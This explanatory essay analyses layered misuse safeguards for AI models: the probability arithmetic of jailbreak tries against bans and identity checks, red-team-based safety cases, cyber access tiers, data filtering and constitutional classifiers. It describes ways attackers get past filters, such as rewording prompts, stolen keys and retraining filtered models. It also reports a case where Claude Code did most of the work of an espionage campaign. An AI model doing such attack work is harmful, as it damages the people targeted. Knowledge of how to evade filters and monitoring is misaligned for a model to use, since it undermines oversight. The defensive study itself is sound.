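If misusers could try as often as they liked, almost all of them would eventually get through. Some layers are valuable mainly because they limit the number of attempts.

A man is trying to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. Each try has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter and a 10% chance of getting his account banned. Otherwise nothing happens and he tries again. The uneventful tries make no difference to the outcome, so his chance of succeeding before the ban is:

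0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If he can open a new account after each ban, he will succeed eventually, with a 50% chance of having done so by about his 70th account. If an identity check limits him to five accounts, his chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.0099)⁵, or about 4.9%.

The ban and the identity check strongly complement each other, because he would eventually get through if he faced only one of them. A ban alone would delay him only as long as it takes to open another account, and he could keep using his five accounts forever if there were only an identity check. Together, the two measures limit his chance of getting through to 4.9%.

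A bug bounty can lower the success rate per try. If outsiders report enough jailbreaks for the developer to halve that rate, to 0.05%, the man's chance over five accounts falls to about 2.5%. Doubling the ban rate to 20% would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. The developer can choose whichever is cheaper, though a stricter ban will also catch more harmless users.

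A safety drill lowers the loss from a success without changing any of these probabilities. If a success would cause $100 million of damage, a 4.9% chance of success gives an expected loss of $4.9 million. If a well-rehearsed response limits the damage to $75 million, the expected loss falls to $3.6 million, or to $1.8 million with the bounty as well.

The result depends heavily on how careful the man is. If he words his requests so innocently that only 1% of tries lead to a ban, his chance of success over five accounts rises from 4.9% to 38%. It also depends on the number of attackers. If a hundred people each have an independent 4.9% chance, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Their chances may not be independent, though, since one who finds a working jailbreak can post it online for the rest.

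### From test results to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this sort of calculation with test results instead of invented numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks identities, bans suspicious users, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates its defences every day.

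Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a misuser would need to ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how long each member spends getting past the defences and how many requests they get answered. The result is a curve that shows how much time an attacker must spend to get a given number of answers, rather than a miss rate for each layer.

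Bans need to be tested separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would learn little about the other layers. In the main test, the developer tells team members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A different team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity check and open new accounts. Where the quickest route would be illegal, experts estimate the time.

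The next step converts time into risk. For any version of the model, the expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the damage one success would do. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all those people. The developer calculates R with the protected model available and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

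The defences enter the calculation through p(t). There they slow a misuser down but don't stop him from getting any particular answer. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers and an unprotected model would supply ten a day, which would take him 30 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting past the defences for all 300 takes another 60 days, he now needs 90.

Suppose also that ten people a year make an attempt, that four of them would persist for 30 days but only one for 90, and that 5% of those who get all their answers go on to cause the harm. The defences then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.2 a year to 0.05. If 0.02 a year would occur without any AI, the model adds 0.18 a year when unprotected and 0.03 with the defences in place. Multiplying each of these increases by D gives the expected damage the model adds per year.

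This approach has an advantage over multiplying miss rates because nobody has to guess a value for β. The red team attacks the refusals and filters at once, so any shared weakness it finds shortens the measured time. That time doesn't account for weaknesses the red team misses, or for the bans, which a different team tests. If one trick both fools the filters and avoids the attention that leads to bans, adding the two times could overstate the protection.

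Clymer and colleagues expect the estimate to go out of date, because far more people will look for jailbreaks after release than before it. In their example, the developer therefore keeps the red team working, possibly as a bug bounty, and promises to strengthen the defences or restrict access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. They also recommend practising that response beforehand.

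To test whether a month would be quick enough, they simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats every defence. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because a novice would still need a long time to finish the work. An attack that needs only a few answers and a few days would leave no time to spare, and they treat this as an unsolved problem.

They accept that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose cautious numbers. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that a fixed number occur each year, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They describe it as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The calculation may be most useful as a list of the quantities a developer would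 have to find out.

### Inputs that nobody has measured well

The most important gap is probably how often layers fail together. Anthropic protects its browser agents with probes that check incoming material and a classifier that checks outgoing actions, and states that the two "fail independently" because they act at different points. That is a reasonable hope, but acting at different points does not guarantee independence, as the students' programs showed. With both layers switched on, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in its extended-thinking mode succeeded. This is a strong result for the pair, but it does not show whether they fail independently, because the comparison did not test each one separately.

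Seeing no successes in 1,290 attempts does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.23%. They were not fully independent, because they came in groups of ten from 129 scenarios. If each group provides little more information than a single attempt, the limit is nearer 2.3%.

Large test counts can mislead for a similar reason. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two versions of the same small model to resist attacks, one on 7,132 working attacks from one automated tool and the other on 4,282 from another. The most effective new attack against each version succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks for the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 for the other. The researchers attribute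 this partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. A developer who treats thousands of such attacks as separate trials will be far too confident in the resulting miss rate.

Published figures on repeated attempts are also scarce. When VentureBeat compared the 2026 safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts. VentureBeat's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a single score is not enough. Without added defences, attacks on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without added defences and 57.1% with them.

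Evidence from real use is more limited than evidence from tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that limited evidence on how well technical measures work across real uses is a key challenge for policymakers, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Calculating the combined effect of the filter, the ban and the identity check would require knowing how often real misusers lose their accounts and how many new ones they can obtain. Developers could use their own records to learn something about how often misusers lose accounts, but these records leave out the misusers whom nobody noticed.

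How many people attempt such harm and how long they persist may be the hardest quantities to estimate. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts for these estimates, but experts have few cases to draw on. How much damage a successful attempt would do and how much a drill would save are nearly as uncertain.

Testing may never establish some of these numbers. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the failure rates are extremely low. The same difficulty applies to any set of layers meant to fail almost never. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 gets through takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and showing the same for one in a million takes about 3 million.

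## Access controls: identity checks, tiered access and staged release

In the example of the filter, the ban and the identity check, the misuser's chance of success stayed below 5% only because he could open at most five accounts. Developers rely on access controls to set such limits. Some of the most detailed public examples come from cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same skills.

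### What an identity check collects

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for access to models with very high misuse potential, or for users who produce large amounts of output. Anthropic's practice is roughly similar. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Claude users may have to verify their identity when they want certain capabilities, or as part of routine platform checks.

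An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs don't count. The person also needs a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie, which presumably makes a stolen document harder to use. Someone who applies on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Another company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents and photographs, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

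Identity checks help to show that a real person or firm is behind an account, but not what they intend to do with it. A passport also does not show that its holder works in security. For the more dangerous capabilities, developers therefore also want evidence about the applicant's work.

### Who gets which capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort verified users into tiers. The table shows their cybersecurity schemes in late 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on what OpenAI tells applicants to Daybreak, its suite of security products. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

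| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
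| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and newer models, and access to specialised cyber models |

For Defense Access, individuals must verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access must show a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, or similar proof. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Every firm must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. These reviews should take two weeks but have been taking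 longer because of high demand. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no deadline.

A developer can create tiers without building a separate model for each. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model that the company released under two names in September 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic redirects requests to write exploits to one of its Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with more permissive safeguards, and only vetted users can use it. Security and the life sciences have separate access programmes, so a penetration tester with Mythos still faces the usual blocks on biology. OpenAI also trains specialised models. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work.

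Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The shift makes sense because a hired security tester and an attacker can send the same request, and a filter cannot tell from the request whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic can at least require a company's internal testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An identity check can therefore complement a filter by supplying information that the filter lacks.

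However, the two layers in a scheme like this do not fail independently, because an impostor who gets past the identity check faces the weaker filter applied to approved users.

### Logs, limits and bans

Because approved users can do more damage, developers want to monitor what they do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags. Anthropic has kept most customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service out of the verification programme because Bedrock did not yet support that human review. Some organisations with an exemption can use the programme without having their data retained, which leaves a gap in the monitoring. OpenAI warned that customers who want no data retention might face limits on its more permissive models, especially if they use another company's platform,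 where OpenAI may know less about who is using the model and why.

A developer can also restrict an account without closing it. Throttling caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time, which matters most when software sends them. Anthropic can narrow an organisation's access, and it limits Red Team and Specialized Access to members of the team named in the application. If an organisation with this access exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra capabilities until it is back within the limit.

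Bans usually need more investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is, and the company bans the accounts involved. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than this, but the analysis included only cases with enough detail to study.

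### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a developer detecting and banning a capable attacker is from September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

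The group launched its campaign undetected, but its sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities.

In this case, hosting the model let Anthropic see activity against many targets at once, while each victim could see only its own network. It also let Anthropic cut the group off from Claude. But the bans came after the break-ins, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to victims' networks to other teams. The warning may have helped those victims more than the bans did.

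Anthropic did not report how many accounts it closed or whether the group returned under other names. It sees only what happens on Claude, so it could not know whether the group moved to a competitor's model.

### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, a developer starts with few users and few applications, and gives more people access as monitoring makes it more confident that the model is safe. Uuk and colleagues added that a developer would have to go through these stages with a hosted model before publishing its parameters, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

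Anthropic's Mythos models are a recent example of staged release. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. The company later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June it launched Fable 5 for general use and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reserved the version with fewer safeguards for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. In August it put Mythos 5 into a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, so that more defenders could benefit from it. The current access tiers, introduced in October, let individual subscribers apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models.

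Access did not widen steadily. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and when the controls ended, Anthropic restored access only for a set of US organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only in the United States.

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported when OpenAI announced the release in September 2026 that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber capabilities. By late November, businesses with Daybreak Red approval could get fewer refusals on Astra, including for their staff with Blue access. Blue access was not enough for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even inside an approved business, and GPT-6 Cyber needed a separate approval on top of Red.

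Monitoring may not have driven these steps. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. In later announcements, the company mentioned better filters, vetting and work with the US government more than anything it learned from monitoring early users. Deciding this way may be sensible, but it differs from the measure the experts rated.

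The experts had mixed views of staged release. Several liked that it gives developers time to notice problems and adapt. Others pointed out that some risks appear only at a larger scale or with more varied users, so a first stage without problems could create false assurance.

### Has it worked?

The best available evidence is indirect and comes from a company judging its own measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the malicious cyber activity it found ran on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none on Fable or Mythos. Across all kinds of misuse, the only case involving Fable or Mythos was one of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy.

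This pattern is what we would expect if access controls worked, but it could have other explanations. Fable and Mythos were available for only a few months of the period. Fable was open to the public, so vetting cannot explain its clean record, and Anthropic credits the safeguards built around the models. The company also selected the most notable cases, and it can report only the misuse it detects. Finally, attackers who could do what they wanted with Opus had little reason to seek access to Mythos, so some of the misuse may have happened on a different model.

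Counts of banned accounts have the same weakness. They show that a developer is enforcing its rules, but not how much harm the bans prevented. To estimate that, we would need to know how many banned users return and how many move elsewhere.

### Objections to access controls

Probably the hardest objection to identity checks is that a state can give its spies genuine passports and set up genuine companies for them. Developers can look beyond the documents. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some of the factors considered, including whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access and whether the capabilities could be diverted. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A front company would need certified staff and a record of real work, but a patient intelligence service has the time and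 money to provide them.

An attacker can also skip the check by stealing the login of someone who passed it. Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software use a model, for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The company's verification programme therefore has rules about customers' security as well as their identity. Its Defense tier initially required keys to expire within seven days, and it bans long-lived keys from 15 December 2026. A seven-day limit would have cut those criminals off much sooner, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

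Banned users can open new accounts, and Anthropic says distillation often involves thousands of fake ones. Where a developer asks for an identity check, each new account requires another document and another face. A banned penetration tester may find it hard to get back into a vetted tier, but he could still open an ordinary account if the developer doesn't ask for ID.

Identity checks also require honest users to hand over personal data. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar reported that some users worried about the company storing their data and using it for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, and does not train models on it. It also says Persona may use the data only for verification and preventing fraud, but users have to take most of these assurances on trust.

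The logs are a separate privacy problem, particularly for businesses with confidential data. Anthropic addresses this with a system that stores prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud. Automated monitoring still runs there, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects confidentiality well, but it may leave a dishonest security team to review its own organisation's misuse.

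These rules restrict some legitimate researchers. A freelance researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but cannot apply for the tiers that allow exploit development, however good her record. For months, organisations outside the United States could not get the newest Mythos models. One expert in the survey by Uuk and colleagues warned that staged release could create inequality in this way, and several doubted that anyone could reliably decide who counts as a good-faith researcher.

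The companies reply that the lower tiers are fairly easy to enter and cover most defensive work. OpenAI wants to use objective criteria and automated checks so that it does not have to decide case by case who may defend themselves. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. These steps help small defenders more than they help independent researchers who study attacks, and it remains unclear how many of these researchers give up or never apply.

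Some of the experts also argued that a misuser could wait for full release. But a staged release still gives defenders some months to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. This head start helps less if defenders are slow to install the fixes, since Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A developer can also decide never to release some capabilities to everyone. After about three months, misusers who waited could use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had blocked in Fable 5, but it still will not write exploits.

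In the 2024 survey, 9% of experts called KYC checks infeasible, meaning they thought scientific and technical understanding was not mature enough to carry them out robustly. Companies have since shown they can check passports at scale, but doubt about robustness remains reasonable because nobody has published how often a determined impostor gets through.

### Making bans and prohibitions enforceable

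An identity check can strengthen other measures even if some impostors pass it. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every access tier. Users who have shown a passport risk more by breaking these rules, because the company can reject their future applications and, if the law requires it, tell investigators who held the account.

A security company that wants to use Claude on behalf of its customers needs separate approval and must name an officer to sign off on its application. If it serves customers without that approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. The risk of removal gives a firm that depends on the model a commercial reason to supervise its own staff, including in cases that Anthropic's filters would not detect.

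## Filtering of training data, requests and answers

A filter can act on the text a model learns from, the requests users send, or the answers the model writes. Filtering the training data limits what the model can do for anyone, including people who download it and retrain it. Filters on requests and answers leave the model's abilities intact and work only while the developer hosts the model, but the developer can adjust them at any time. Changing the training data means training the model again.

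### Scoring and removing documents

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use software to score each document and remove those that score above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such system, intended to produce a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal.

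An existing language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple search then checked every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed and stayed in the collection. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then examine the rest and estimate how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier is useful because a word list cannot distinguish a paper on altering a virus from a school lesson that mentions pathogens. The word list saves money because the classifier has to examine only a small fraction of the text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

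The researchers compared a strict and a lenient version of the filter. Both used only the word list on the main body of training data, removing 8.4% of its documents. In the final phase of training, which uses more specialised text, the strict version again used only the word list and removed 9.4% of documents. The lenient version added the classifier and removed 5.0%, keeping almost half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed.

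### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model did not see the options together. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

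The more important test was whether further training could give the models the knowledge that had been filtered out. Earlier protections typically failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This is likely because circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model never acquired it.

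Still, 10,000 steps is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, because the collection they used, with its accompanying tests, cost over $200,000 to make. It is unknown how much material an attacker would need.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model answered well because it could still read and reason about text it had never seen in training. This matters for any model that can search the web. Adding circuit breaking largely solved the problem. The two measures complement each other because filtering withstands retraining, while circuit breaking limits what the model does with supplied text. But none of the combinations resisted an attacker who both retrained the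 model and supplied the text.

The failure may be less serious than it sounds, because an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it himself. The model therefore helps him less than if it supplied the knowledge itself. For a hosted model, the weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive biology out of the model and keep it in a separate library that only trusted users can connect. Vetted laboratories could then use the knowledge, while an impostor who fooled the model would still be kept out unless he also passed the identity check.

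These were small models without chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to build anything. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, but can learn rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost any text.

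### Removing words instead of documents

When a document contains one harmful paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard a lot of harmless text or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore tried removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document.

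The researchers' models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few for dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both methods worked better as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

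A lower filtering threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to ability in biology. Their token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which addresses a common worry that a model with no knowledge of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it.

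Several experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that removing specialised material from training data could reduce CBRN risks, but others warned that models might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from safe data. Thorough filtering would take a lot of work and might weaken the model, and much scientific information has both good and bad uses. One expert expected filtering to work better for models of the next two years than for more advanced ones.

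Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, since filtering became more effective as models got larger. However, their largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and they did not test whether a very capable model could work out the missing knowledge from the science that remained in its training data. The experts were also fairly confident that data filtering would reduce bias. The results on toxic text give some reason to doubt this, although bias and toxicity are different problems.

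It is hard to tell how far companies have adopted these methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained exactly what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific. The model's developers removed duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content, and postponed detection tailored to individual harms until future training.

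### How a classifier learns what to block

Since a useful model will always retain some knowledge that people could misuse, hosted models also have filters on requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built one set. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what users may and may not get. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories included explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden ones included acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block anything on the same topic.

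A language model then wrote thousands of requests and answers for each side of the list. Software translated and rephrased them, and disguised some as known kinds of jailbreak, so that the classifier would not depend on particular wording. The researchers added ordinary harmless conversations and trained a smaller language model to tell the two groups apart. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

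The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Users didn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer, but the classifier had to judge unfinished text and couldn't tell from a harmless introduction whether something harmful would follow.

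Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to break an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block chemical-weapons information. They tested it on jailbreak attempts using techniques absent from its training. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

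A separate test of the prototype's classifiers measured each layer's contribution. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its refusal training, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The request classifier therefore missed about one in seven of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone, and the answer classifier missed about one in four of the rest. The answer classifier was tested only on attacks that had already got past the request classifier, so its higher miss rate does not necessarily mean it is weaker. The sample came from people who were often rewording the questions to get round the filters, so the success rates were low even without the classifiers and are not comparable with the 86%.

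### Cheap checks first

Checking requests and answers separately missed some harmful answers that look harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate checks with an "exchange classifier" that checks each answer together with its request. This worked better but took 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange first and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

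The final design uses even less computing by making a probe the first check. A model produces long lists of internal numbers at every token it writes. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. This needs almost no extra computing because the model has already calculated the numbers. The probe also averages its scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word does not trigger it.

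Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
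| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to costs, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. This saving is the clearest improvement and is large enough to decide whether a company can afford to check all of its traffic.

The other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table lists 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

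The robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests. The final design is probably stronger, but one vulnerability is not enough to show by how much. Expert testers have also defeated stacked filters of this kind, though this took substantial effort.

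The study's best evidence on complementary layers is a comparison of the scores that the probe and the separate classifiers gave the same 7,000 or so attack exchanges. Two separate classifiers' scores matched each other more closely than the probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, even though the probe needs almost no extra computation. This is probably because the probe works from the protected model's internal numbers, while both classifiers work from the text and, as models from the same company, may miss the same attacks.

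### One billion messages

Harmful requests may be much rarer than 0.05% of all requests, so even a filter with a refusal rate of 0.05% may refuse mostly harmless ones. Suppose users send a billion messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 990 harmful messages and raises about a million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

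This is the base-rate problem. If h is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is:

hc ÷ [hc + (1 − h)f]

Here h is one in a million and f is one in a thousand, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Catching every harmful message would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. f has to be about as small as h for half of the flags to be correct.

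A second filter can achieve this. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its errors independently, and checks only the messages the first one flagged. It wrongly confirms 0.1% of the million false alarms, or about 1,000, and correctly confirms 99% of the 990 harmful messages, or about 980. Almost half of the remaining flags are therefore correct. If a person needed one minute to review each flag, the work would fall from about 16,700 hours to 33.

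But this rule lets through ten more harmful messages, because it blocks a message only when both filters flag it. The developer could instead block a message whenever either filter flags it, which would let through fewer harmful messages but block more harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 990 | 10 | About 1,000,000 |
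| Act only if both filters flag it | 980 | 20 | About 1,000 |
| Act if either filter flags it | 999.9 | 0.1 | About 2,000,000 |

### Both filters or either one

The same pattern holds for any two filters. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of harmful messages they miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of harmless messages they wrongly flag. If the filters err independently and the developer acts only when both agree:

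- false alarms: f₁ × f₂
- misses: m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

If the developer acts when either one flags a message:

- false alarms: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- misses: m₁ × m₂

When the error rates are small, the last term in each sum hardly matters. Requiring both flags before acting therefore multiplies the false-alarm rates and roughly adds the miss rates, and acting on either flag does the reverse.

The multiplication rule for independent layers applies when any one layer can stop an attack on its own, which is the "either" rule. Under this rule, each added layer stops more misuse but also blocks more harmless users. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 0.1%, but if each also blocks 1% of harmless users, together they block almost 3%.

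Real filters rarely err independently. If one filter wrongly flags a chemistry student's question, another probably will too, so a second filter might confirm 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%. That would leave 100,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Requiring both filters to agree also adds fewer misses than the formula predicts if they tend to catch the same harmful messages. Shared errors reduce both the benefit and the drawback of whichever rule the developer chooses.

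A developer can also make the first filter oversensitive and act only on messages that the second also flags. Suppose the first filter flags 5.5% of harmless messages but misses only 0.1% of harmful ones, and the second is unchanged. If they err independently, the pair catches 989 of the 1,000 harmful messages, almost as many as the single filter did, and raises about 55,000 false alarms instead of a million.

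In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a billion exchanges, about 55 million would be checked again and 500,000 refused. The published figures do not show how many of the refused exchanges were harmful.

The second stage in that system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier, weighted 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, and compares the result with a threshold. A high score from one can therefore outweigh a slightly low score from the other, which neither the "both" rule nor the "either" rule allows.

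The best rule depends on what happens to a flagged message. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police can do serious harm to an innocent person, so it makes sense to require agreement first. Passing a question to a weaker model does much less harm, so a developer that does this can accept more false alarms. Anthropic does this with many flagged requests to its Opus 5 and Fable models, as its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

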